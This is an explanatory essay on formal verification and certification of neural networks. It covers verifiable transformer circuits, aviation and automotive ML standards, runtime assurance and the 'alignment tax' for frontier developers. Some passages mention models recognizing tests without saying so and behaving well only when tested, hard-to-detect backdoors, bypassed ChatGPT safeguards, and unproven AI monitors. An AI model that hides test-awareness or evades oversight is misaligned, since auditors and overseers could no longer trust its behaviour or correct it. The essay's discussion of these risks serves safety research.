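Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4 already divide many of their weights among experts, but developers design this division for efficiency. Mack and colleagues explain that loading an expert's weights from memory is slow, so using an expert is efficient only when many tokens in a batch need it. Developers therefore usually train the model to spread tokens evenly among experts. A module built for one readable concept might be needed only once per batch, which would make it inefficient to load.

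Each expert is dense inside, and all the experts add their outputs to the same residual stream, so later layers can mix them. The router also gives a verifier more cases to check. If it picks 8 of 64 experts, a single layer has about 4.4 billion possible combinations.

Experiments so far don't suggest that dividing a network into experts makes its neurons much easier to interpret. Cammarata found neurons in dense and mixture-of-experts models about equally readable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, did find that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations on each pass through a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Gao and colleagues think that combining experts with sparse weights could improve both speed and readability.

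### An explanation is not a proof

Researchers usually test an explanation on a sample of text and report an average. For example, Tigges and colleagues' descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire in a passage, when the alternative is random text. This helps an investigator, but a proof must also cover the remaining cases, which an attacker can search for.

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits aren't fully faithful to the model. Freezing the rest of the network at its average activations removes variation that might matter. The circuits did much worse on a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other text. Even the string-closing explanation is approximate, because it treats the last token's query as constant, and making the query exactly constant slightly raises the model's loss on general code.

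Approximating a dense model has the same problem. At high sparsity, Yan and colleagues got a lower loss by fitting their matrices to activations from ordinary text than by fitting them to the weights alone, but the product of those matrices was further from the original matrix (a relative error of 41.5% vs. 36.6% at 75% sparsity). Because the fit is most accurate on ordinary text, unusual inputs may produce larger errors. A proof about the replacement would apply to the original model only with a bound on those errors.

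To turn a circuit into a proof, a solver would have to check the circuit on every input in a specified set, and the proof would also have to bound the effect of everything outside the circuit. Small circuits are easier to check, but the bound still involves the whole network.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team described its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team followed in December 2026 and now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems.

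A partial reading can be enough for such work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. Auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 used this method to find cases in which the model had recognized a test without mentioning it. They checked their findings with other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions.

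## Transformers rebuilt so that a solver can check parts of them

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) rebuilds small language models so that a solver can either prove a claim about one of their circuits or return a counterexample.

### Replacing the operations that defeat solvers

Solvers cope well with linear equations and with functions made of a few linear pieces, such as ReLU. Standard transformers also contain operations of other kinds:

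| Operation | Difficulty | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Exponentials and division | Sparsemax |
| Layer normalization | Division by a spread that varies with the input | Division by a constant |
| GELU, the usual activation in GPT-2 | A smooth curve with no linear pieces | LeakyReLU |
| Query times key, attention weight times value | Both factors vary with the input | Attention weights set by a short program |

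Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every attention score and sets negative results to zero. It chooses the threshold so that the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, whereas softmax gives 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Once we know which scores exceed the threshold, every step is linear. LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has two linear pieces.

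These changes don't remove the products. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) used sparsemax in a transformer with about 1,600 units that predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane. It was right 98.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the softmax version. But the solver's problem still included about 700 quadratic constraints. Checking one input took 223 seconds on average, even with two speedups and only the last of ten time steps allowed to change.

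Each of Somani's program heads computes its attention weights from a short rule about tokens and their positions, such as "put all the weight on the last quotation mark", instead of from the product of queries and keys. These weights are constants for a given prompt, so the head's output is a linear function of the values.

### Removing layer normalization

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2 after training. They made each normalization step divide by a fixed average spread instead of one that varies with the input. This makes the step linear, so a developer can merge it into the next layer's weights. Replacing every step at once ruined the models, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned in between.

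Without normalization, the models' loss on web text was 0.014 to 0.067 higher than that of models fine-tuned equally long with normalization. For the largest model, GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters, the difference was 0.025, and the whole procedure took 26 processor-hours. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. The amount of fine-tuning data grew more slowly than model size, which suggests that the method could work on larger models, though training was unstable and needed a lot of tuning.

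The altered GPT-2 XL fails badly on rare inputs. On 10,000 samples from another text collection, its mean loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Three samples caused nearly all of the increase. Each contained a character sequence missing from the fine-tuning text, such as a line break followed by a tab, and the loss on some later tokens reached the millions. Normalization limits the size of the final vector and therefore how confident the model can be. Removing it makes the model easier to analyze but leaves almost no limit on its confidence in a wrong answer.

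### Four properties of a circuit

Somani's main task is closing a quotation with the right mark. The proofs compare the scores of only two tokens, the single and double quotation marks. Each circuit is a set of connections, or edges, and everything outside it contributes zero. The solver checks four properties over a fixed list of prompts:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit picks the same token as a simple reference program on every prompt.
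- **Invariance.** Prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same answer.
- **Edge necessity.** For every edge, removing it changes the answer on at least one prompt.
- **Robustness.** The answer stays the same if every entry of the final vector changes by up to ε.

Even when every edge in a circuit is necessary, a smaller circuit may exist. If one edge adds 1 to a score and another subtracts 1, removing either alone may change the answer even though removing both would not.

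Without a final normalization step, robustness has an exact formula, as it does for a network whose units are all stable. The largest safe change is the winning token's margin over a rival token, divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' output weights. For example, if the margin is 0.4 and the sum is 20, the largest safe change is 0.02.

Somani first proved all four properties in a model with about 8,000 parameters, for quotation marks and for a similar task with square and curly brackets. Each task had only 128 possible inputs. The model used a piecewise linear form of normalization, which made proofs unreliable. After the model was retrained, the verifier could neither prove nor rule out robustness at any tested radius, because half the inputs lay close to a boundary between linear pieces. A model retrained without normalization was proved robust at every tested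 radius.

### Why finding a circuit failed

The larger model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The table shows how its loss on web text changed as Somani made each replacement. The last figure comes from the reported perplexity, which is e raised to the loss.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 3.134 |
| With sparsemax | 3.197 |
| With LeakyReLU as well | 3.197 |
| With normalization removed | 3.206 |
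| With program heads | 3.241 |

Removing normalization included 5,000 extra training steps that the comparison model didn't get, so its true cost may be somewhat higher than 0.009.

Somani then searched this model for circuits that do each task, before adding any programs. Each chosen circuit had to give the right answer on prompts not used in the search.

| Prompts used in the search | New prompts | Quotation circuit: correct | Bracket circuit: correct |
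|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the last round, the quotation circuit had 17 edges and failed on one prompt. The bracket circuit failed on none, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads, so the search had hardly simplified the model. Both tasks require finding an opening mark and copying its type, so the difference must come from how training happened to distribute the computation across the network.

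A circuit search based on examples keeps the edges that matter on those examples. In the full network, the deleted edges still add small amounts to the scores, which can decide the answer on a new prompt where the scores are nearly tied. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the same weakness in small image classifiers, where tiny input changes made circuits found from examples disagree with the full network. Their method instead runs a verifier during the search and deletes a component only if the verifier proves that the circuit still matches the network throughout a region of inputs. This guarantees the match in that region, but it requires a network that the verifier can already handle.

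### How training routed around the program

So Somani built a circuit instead. The quotation circuit relied on two attention heads. Somani replaced both with programs, then retrained the model to restore its accuracy. The retrained model answered every prompt correctly, even after Somani removed both programs. The training loss rewards right answers whatever path the information takes, so gradient descent can strengthen another path and leave the programs unused. This also happened in the 8,000-parameter model. When Somani penalized the use of another path there, the mechanism moved to a different head.

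In the larger model, most of the other path existed before Somani installed any program. Without those two heads, the model already answered 1,256 of 1,280 prompts correctly, so retraining only had to extend that path to the remaining 24.

The solution was to freeze every weight outside the program heads and train only the matrices that read values into those heads and write their output. Removing the heads also removes everything that training changed, so training can't create or strengthen a bypass. After this training, the full model answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, and removing the heads brought the number of correct answers back to 1,256.

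One of the two heads proved unnecessary. The final circuit has three edges, which run from the token vectors to the first feed-forward layer, then to one program head, then to the output scores. Gao and colleagues found a string-closing circuit with the same outline in a weight-sparse model.

### What Somani proved

The circuit passed all four checks on the 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. For a given prompt, the attention weights are constants and the verifier can work out exactly which piece of each LeakyReLU applies. The circuit then reduces to arithmetic with fractions, so the solver doesn't have to search. An earlier encoding, which kept every intermediate variable, took 494 seconds to set up for one prompt. At that rate, all of them would have taken about a week.

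Proving equivalence on a finite list of prompts amounts to running the circuit on each one in exact arithmetic. Only the robustness proof covers infinitely many cases. It shows that each entry of the final vector can change by at least 0.015 without changing the answer. These changes are inside the network, and the proof doesn't identify which changes to the text could cause them.

The result applies to a modified model choosing between two tokens. It doesn't extend to prompts outside the list, where the solver found a counterexample. It also describes the circuit with the rest of the network switched off. Since the full model gets 98% of the answers right without the program heads, the proof doesn't establish that the full model relies on the verified circuit. Somani did not build or verify a bracket circuit at this scale.

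### Certificates for whole blocks

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, tries to cover whole models by certifying one transformer block at a time. Each block gets a replacement, and a certificate records how far the replacement's output differs from the original's on a set of prompts. A theorem then combines the blocks. If replacement i is never off by more than εᵢ and both versions of each block have a Lipschitz constant of at most Lᵢ, then

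total error ≤ sum over all blocks of (εᵢ × the constants of all later blocks).

If two blocks each have an error of 0.01 and a constant of 3, the total error is at most 0.01 · 3 + 0.01 = 0.04. Andric checked the theorem's proof with the proof checker Lean.

The theorem is sound, but the experiments don't meet its conditions. The theorem requires error limits that hold for every input, but Andric measured the errors on at most ten short prompts totaling 251 tokens. It also requires Lipschitz constants that hold everywhere. Andric assumes these, and the bounds computed for the feed-forward parts hold only within a small region.

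Even if the computed constants were valid everywhere, the resulting error bound would be too loose to be useful. For five of the 22 blocks in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the constants range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If every block had a constant of 160,000, the bound would allow an error of 0.002 in the first block to grow to more than 10¹⁰⁶, whereas the largest error Andric measured was about 2.

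The replacements were also copies of the original weights in another format, so the small errors mainly show that two programs do the same calculation, not that anyone has found a simpler description of a block. The certificates do let an outsider confirm which weights Andric tested and repeat the measurements.

### Which costs were small

The loss in Somani's model rose by about 0.11 in total, which raised its perplexity by 11%. That is a modest drawback compared with the 100 to 1,000 times as much compute that weight-sparse models need, although Somani measured only perplexity and did not test broader abilities. Researchers can keep normalization during training, when it is most useful, and remove it afterward, but nobody in these studies has done so with a model larger than GPT-2 XL.

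The human effort was much larger relative to the result. For one choice between two tokens, Somani had to define the task, write a reference program, assemble the prompts, run three rounds of searches and find a training method that didn't bypass the program. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a related difficulty with small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the model, and small errors with no apparent structure added up until they weakened the bounds.

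AI could do some of this work. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write 1,664 Python programs that imitate attention heads, for about $150. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three language models with these programs raised perplexity by 16% in the best case. But many of the programs put most of their attention weight on the first token, and a substantial share of heads had no close match. The method also accepts approximate fits, whereas Somani required exact answers.

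Extending the check to many more prompts is harder. After setup, Somani's verifier takes about 0.04 seconds per prompt, so a million prompts would take about 11 hours. There are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, so covering them all would require reasoning about many prompts at once, and the attention weights would then no longer be constants.

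## How aviation and road vehicles certify machine learning

Proofs about language models so far cover single circuits in small models. Aviation and car regulators have to decide how to certify trained networks before better proofs exist, because manufacturers already want to use them. Aviation authorities have mainly restricted which tasks a network may be used for, while car authorities rely more on structured safety arguments and driving records.

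### Evidence in proportion to harm

Before certifying an aircraft system, engineers work out what would happen if it failed. The severity of the effect determines the system's design assurance level. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets objectives for each level.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Number of objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every branch, and every condition's separate effect on a decision |
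| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every branch |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

The objectives cover how engineers specify, write, review and test the software, because operating hours alone can't provide enough evidence. On large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

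The required level also depends on the aircraft. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), level D may be enough for a system whose failure could cause a small drone to lose control.

### Why trained networks don't fit the rules

DO-178C relies on traceability. Engineers break a requirement such as "warn the pilot when another aircraft is 30 seconds away" into more detailed requirements, then write code to meet them. Reviewers trace the links between requirements and code in both directions to find missing functions and code that no requirement calls for.

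Training breaks these links. Nobody can point to the weights that implement the 30-second warning, or show that a given weight serves no other purpose. The FAA adds that engineers may be unable to identify the ways a network could fail, which they need to know for a conventional failure analysis.

Coverage tests also lose their value. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The code is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions that runs for every input. Even if each ReLU contains a branch, one input will usually turn some units on and others off, which exercises both sides of the branch.

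In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed "learning assurance" to fill this gap. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the network on separate data. They would also have to give evidence that the network generalizes and tolerates small input changes, and that the version running on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained.

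Proofs could supply part of this evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal methods, and that the FAA expects developers to set requirements for a network's sensitivity to input changes. A Lipschitz bound or certified radius measures that sensitivity, but neither measure would show that the training data covered the right weather, runways or aircraft.

### What aviation authorities allow

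EASA classifies uses of machine learning by autonomy as well as by the severity of a failure. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, the system can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or not at all. Even a system that only informs a pilot can be safety-critical.

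| Document | Uses it covers | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Autonomy Levels 1 and 2, with assurance level C or D for airborne systems | Assurance levels A and B, reinforcement learning, autonomy Level 3 |
| FAA roadmap, 2024 | Fixed networks, starting with less critical functions | No established route for networks that learn in operation |
| Draft of ED-324/ARP6983, 2025 | Fixed networks trained on labeled data, up to level C | Levels A and B, reinforcement learning, learning in operation |

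EASA says developers still lack accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data, to level D. It also doesn't let developers assign a network a lower level just because the network is one part of a larger system.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" networks, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" networks, which change while in use. The FAA can assess a learned network before use. Developers can retrain the network on new data, but every new version needs its own safety assurance. Assuring a learning network would require assuring the learning process itself, which the FAA regards as a research problem.

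The FAA is gaining experience through individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one by Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. A compact neural network recommends cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is level D. The FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, but that agreement offers little guidance on certifying networks whose mistakes a pilot couldn't correct.

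ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to give both authorities a common standard. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), developers can't use the draft if the hazard assessment calls for anything above level C. For air traffic systems, which have their own scale, the draft allows one level higher than EASA's 2024 limit. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. Publication was planned for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on December 31, with a study of reinforcement learning to follow in 2027.

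The two authorities also disagree about what to emphasize. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on how developers build a network and gives too little attention to evaluating the finished one.

EASA hasn't finished its binding rules either. It published its first proposal in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to respond to comments on that proposal, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

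EASA (2026) has drafted wider guidance that includes reinforcement learning and Level 3 automation. According to an essay on the draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. The draft also covers large language models, with strict limits on how safety-critical their uses can be, but excludes artificial general intelligence as "outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

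### ACAS Xu: compressing a table into networks

The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified come from research on ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. The system can advise an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or to do nothing ("clear of conflict"). Its designers used a probabilistic model of encounters to score each of these options in each situation.

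Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in a version of this table that covered about 120 million situations. With five scores for each situation, the table held 600 million numbers and took up 2.4 gigabytes, a lot for aircraft computers. The 45 networks that Katz and colleagues verified have about 600,000 parameters in total, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each, a thousandth of the table's size.

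Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. Five other checks ran out of time, and 36 found counterexamples. In 35 of those 36, each on a different network, "clear of conflict" could get the worst score even though the intruder was distant and much slower. In the remaining one, the intruder was far above or below and the previous advice was a weak left turn. The network should have repeated that advice or advised "clear of conflict", but for some inputs it did neither.

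A short list of properties leaves most situations unchecked, but the table itself can serve as a much fuller specification. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) divided the inputs into small boxes and checked whether the network's advice in each box agreed with the table's. Where they couldn't establish agreement, a safety net uses the original table entries instead of the network's advice.

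This design limits the damage from a badly trained network but uses some extra memory. If the safety net had to keep 5% of a 2.4-gigabyte table, those entries would take up 120 megabytes, 50 times as much as the networks. A network that is easier to verify would need a smaller safety net.

Matching the table doesn't prove that aircraft will never collide, because the table depends on assumptions about how aircraft move, how quickly they respond and how accurate the sensors are. The networks remain a research alternative, since the 2020 industry standard for ACAS Xu specifies tables.

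### Runtime assurance

The ACAS Xu safety net relies on checks made before flight, whereas runtime assurance monitors a system as it operates. An unverified component controls the system while a verified monitor checks whether the system is nearing a limit. If it is, a switch transfers control to a simple fallback before the system crosses that limit.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the basic design, called the simplex architecture. The Boeing 777, for example, paired a sophisticated flight controller with a simpler one based on the older 747. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017, applies the idea to aircraft with functions too complex to certify by ordinary means.

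Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must stay inside a fence. The drone approaches the fence at 10 meters per second, and the fallback can brake at 4 meters per second squared. Switching takes half a second, during which the network might accelerate at up to 2 meters per second squared. In that time the drone covers

10 · 0.5 + ½ · 2 · 0.5² = 5.25 meters

and reaches 11 meters per second. Braking then takes 11²/(2 · 4) = 15.1 meters. The monitor must therefore take over at least 20.4 meters from the fence, plus any error in the measured position. The proof needs only the drone's physical limits, so it holds for any network.

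With brakes half as strong, the distance rises to 35.5 meters. A weaker fallback therefore reduces performance near the fence, because it must take over from the network earlier and more often, but it doesn't affect performance elsewhere.

The argument requires a boundary that the monitor can measure reliably and a fallback known to be safe from every state in which it might take over. Hovering may be safe for a small drone with a charged battery, but an airplane can't stop in midair. The monitor must also use evidence that doesn't depend on the network. If a faulty network both estimates the drone's position and steers it, a monitor that relies on that estimate may not detect the fault.

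EASA recommends a similar arrangement to compensate for gaps in learning assurance and explainability. A monitor checks the network's output and, if necessary, disables the system and switches to a conventional backup. This can't compensate for a missing safety or security assessment.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars, has a counterpart to aviation's assurance levels. It rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people can avoid harm. Together these ratings set an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. For a potentially fatal hazard in a common situation, the level is B if nearly all drivers could avoid the harm and D if most could not. Removing the driver can therefore raise the level even if the rest of the car stays the same.

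But a network can fail to detect a pedestrian at night even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448 addresses such hazards, which come from the limits of the intended function. Developers following the standard look for conditions that trigger dangerous behavior, reduce the known risks and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both approaches to AI and adds guidance on training data and on arguing that an AI component is safe enough.

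Nobody can list every street scene or define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case. This is a structured argument that divides a claim such as "the car is acceptably safe in this city" into smaller claims and supports each with tests, simulations, analysis or operating data. Reviewers can challenge each step, but the argument can still omit a hazard nobody thought of.

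In countries that use type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle design before sale. The first UN regulation for automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, limited the function to 60 kilometers per hour on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles combine a review of the manufacturer's safety case with audits, track and road tests, and reporting after approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal vehicle standards, and the federal regulator relies heavily on crash reports and recalls.

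The EU rules suggest a target of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that cars meet this target would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 5,000 cars, each driving 16 hours a day, would cover that in about a year. Driving statistics can therefore provide evidence that cars meet their target, but aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is too strict to test this way in practice.

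However, most of that evidence comes after deployment. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as US drivers. Comparing less severe crashes takes fewer miles. Researchers at Waymo reported that over 56.7 million miles, its driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This is direct evidence of real-world safety, although Waymo produced the comparison itself and changed its software during that period. The result also applies only to the places and conditions in which the cars drove.

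### What the limits cost

Aviation keeps neural networks out of the most critical roles, does not let them learn in operation and, for now, rules out the greatest autonomy. Manufacturers pay for the extra evidence and probably pass some of the cost on to airlines and passengers. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the two authorities don't agree on a common process, duplicate certification could make machine learning too expensive to use. All three work for aerospace companies, so they have an interest in simpler approval, but satisfying two sets of rules does add cost.

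These restrictions are easier to accept because aircraft can already fly without neural networks. If a network can't meet the rules, designers can keep the table, the conventional algorithm or the pilot, though they give up some efficiency or a new function.

Car makers accept limits on speed, roads and weather, which make their product less useful to customers, and they pay for additional sensors and testing. Other road users bear some of the remaining risk while safety data accumulates, though they also benefit if the cars turn out to be safer than human drivers.

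### Where the comparison with general-purpose models holds

The comparison works best when a company uses a general-purpose model for one defined task. The company can then assess the harm from a failure, freeze the model version and restrict what the model can do. Runtime assurance can also work for some software agents. A simple program can block payments above $100 or changes outside one folder, whatever led the model to attempt them. Both limits are measurable, and the fallback is to reject the action.

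Even then, stopping isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so the fallback must also restore the old version. Nobody has a boundary for harmful advice, deception or help with a weapon that is as clear as the distance to a fence. A second model can check for such behavior, but that monitor is also a network without a proof.

Assigning an assurance level also requires knowing how a component will be used. An aircraft manufacturer can assign level D to an altitude recommendation because it knows what the pilot and the other systems will do. The developer of a general-purpose model sells the same weights for writing jokes and for running laboratory equipment. A single level for every use would require either too much evidence for the harmless uses or too little for the dangerous ones.

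Operating statistics help estimate the risk of frequent harms, such as errors in routine coding, but are much less useful for a catastrophe that might happen once or an attacker who searches for the rare input that causes a failure. Copies of a model also share weights, so one flaw can affect millions of users at once.

Restricting what a neural network is used for is also a smaller loss for an aircraft than for a frontier model. An aircraft can use a neural network for cruising altitudes and conventional software for everything critical. Customers pay for a frontier model because it can handle tasks that nobody specified in advance, so restricting it to a defined list of tasks would remove much of its value.

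## Whether the capability cost should decide if frontier developers must give guarantees

Developers are unlikely to choose a design that makes a frontier model a hundred times as expensive to train and run. Whether a government should require guarantees anyway depends partly on what happens to developers that comply while others don't.

### The alignment tax

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes in *Desiderata for AI alignment* that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI system, because one can build a spreadsheet instead. The question is how much a developer has to sacrifice. In a 2019 talk, Christiano called this sacrifice the "alignment tax" and credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The talk is the earliest use of the term that Wiktionary lists.

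Christiano wants safety methods that barely make AI systems less competitive. Without a common rule, the most efficient systems will tend to come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe, so a careful developer that accepts a disadvantage alone falls behind competitors without making the world much safer. It is also very hard to predict how uncompetitive a demanding method will be, so it is easy to be too optimistic. Christiano would count a method as successful if the share of resources devoted to safety fell toward zero as systems became more powerful. Of the designs that developers have tried at scale, only the norm constraints that stabilize training come close to meeting this test, and they don't produce certificates.

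In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike describes three kinds of tax: lost performance, development costs and delays before release. Lost performance can be expressed as the extra compute a safer model needs to match an unconstrained one. If the safer model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. A design that needs 10 times as much compute has a tax of 900%, and weight-sparse transformers, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much, have a tax of 9,900% to 99,900%.

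Leike thinks even a 10% penalty might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch models. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. People adopted those two more widely, though the products also differed in other ways. Leike makes an exception for AI systems that do alignment research. They don't compete for customers, so a tenfold or even hundredfold penalty could be acceptable.

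### Who a common rule would bind

This argument is much weaker if a rule binds every developer, because a developer loses customers only to competitors that don't accept the same loss of capability. In aviation, every manufacturer has to meet the same software objectives, so none can undercut the others by skipping them. Customers would still get less capable models than they would without the rule. Christiano expects society to accept some loss of capability, but thinks a larger loss makes coordination harder.

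Foreign competitors are the most obvious gap in a US rule. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model trailed the leading models by about three to six months. If the rule set US developers back by more than that, the most capable model on the market could be one it doesn't cover. An international agreement would close this gap, but in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann considers timely agreement on a common safety procedure less likely than it seemed in 2024.

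Models with published weights are harder still to control. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model anywhere, and a later rule can't recall the copies. The British programme had originally assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's website, rapid progress has since falsified that assumption. (ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a public research funder.)

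Domestic enforcement looks more manageable, because few companies train frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. But it warns that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. In the US, that agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

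Proofs would reduce this workload, since a small program can check a proof that took enormous effort to find. The agency would still have to confirm that the proof applies to the weights and arithmetic the company actually uses. Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem, especially when a company wants to keep its weights secret.

### Turning compute into delay

A compute penalty can be converted into time. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer can reach today's capabilities with a sixth of the compute after one year and a thirty-sixth after two. A design that needs P times as much compute as an unconstrained model therefore reaches today's capabilities, on today's budget, after

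ln(P) / ln(6) years.

| Compute penalty | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.4 years |
| 10 times | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.9 years |

By the same formula, a lead of three to six months would offset a penalty of only about 1.6 to 2.4 times. None of the readable or certifiable language models described so far has a penalty that low.

These delays depend on several assumptions, most importantly that the penalty stays constant as models grow. If it instead started at 1,000 and doubled every year, the constrained design would gain only threefold a year. It would take 6.3 years to reach today's frontier and would fall further behind the frontier as it advanced. If the penalty grew sixfold a year, the design would never catch up. Nobody has measured the penalty of any of these designs at frontier scale.

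The calculation also assumes that constrained designs benefit from the same improvements as unconstrained ones, but some improvements don't carry over. Mixture-of-experts routing and 16-bit arithmetic make models cheaper to train or run, but they also make Lipschitz certificates harder or impossible to obtain.

The lag would be shorter if every developer also tripled its compute each year. Effective compute would then grow 18-fold a year, and the delays for penalties of 10 and 1,000 would fall to 0.8 and 2.4 years. But each year of delay would represent a larger difference in capability.

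Finally, the formula assumes that more compute would let a design match an ordinary model. No language model with a small Lipschitz bound has matched an ordinary one on general text, so there is no known compute penalty to put into the formula for these models.

How much a delay matters depends on the danger. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes whether a safe system performs as well as its rivals, costs as little, and is ready as early. An operator worried about an accident in a power station can wait 1.3 years for a verified controller. But if a verified system arrives 1.3 years after the first system able to carry out a devastating cyberattack, it offers no protection in the meantime, unless the rule also keeps the unverified one from being built or released.

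### The case for requiring guarantees anyway

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe. They propose an approach with three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
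- **A verifier** produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided that the world behaves as modeled.

For the drone that had to stay inside a fence, the world model is the drone's speed and braking power, the specification is "never cross the fence", and the verifier calculates how far from the fence the fallback must take over.

Supporters of requiring guarantees mainly argue that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. A model that can detect tests could behave well only during them. More testing makes some of these failures less likely, but it can't rule them out.

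They also compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for the value of theory but weaker evidence for the value of proofs, since engineers still rely on measured material strengths, safety margins and inspections.

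Dalrymple and colleagues think their approach could plausibly remain competitive. One reason may be how broadly they define a guarantee. It can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier uses more compute. The guarantee also applies to a whole system, including hardware and other software. A developer could therefore put an unconstrained model behind a verified gatekeeper that blocks unsafe actions, and so avoid most of the accuracy losses of certified networks.

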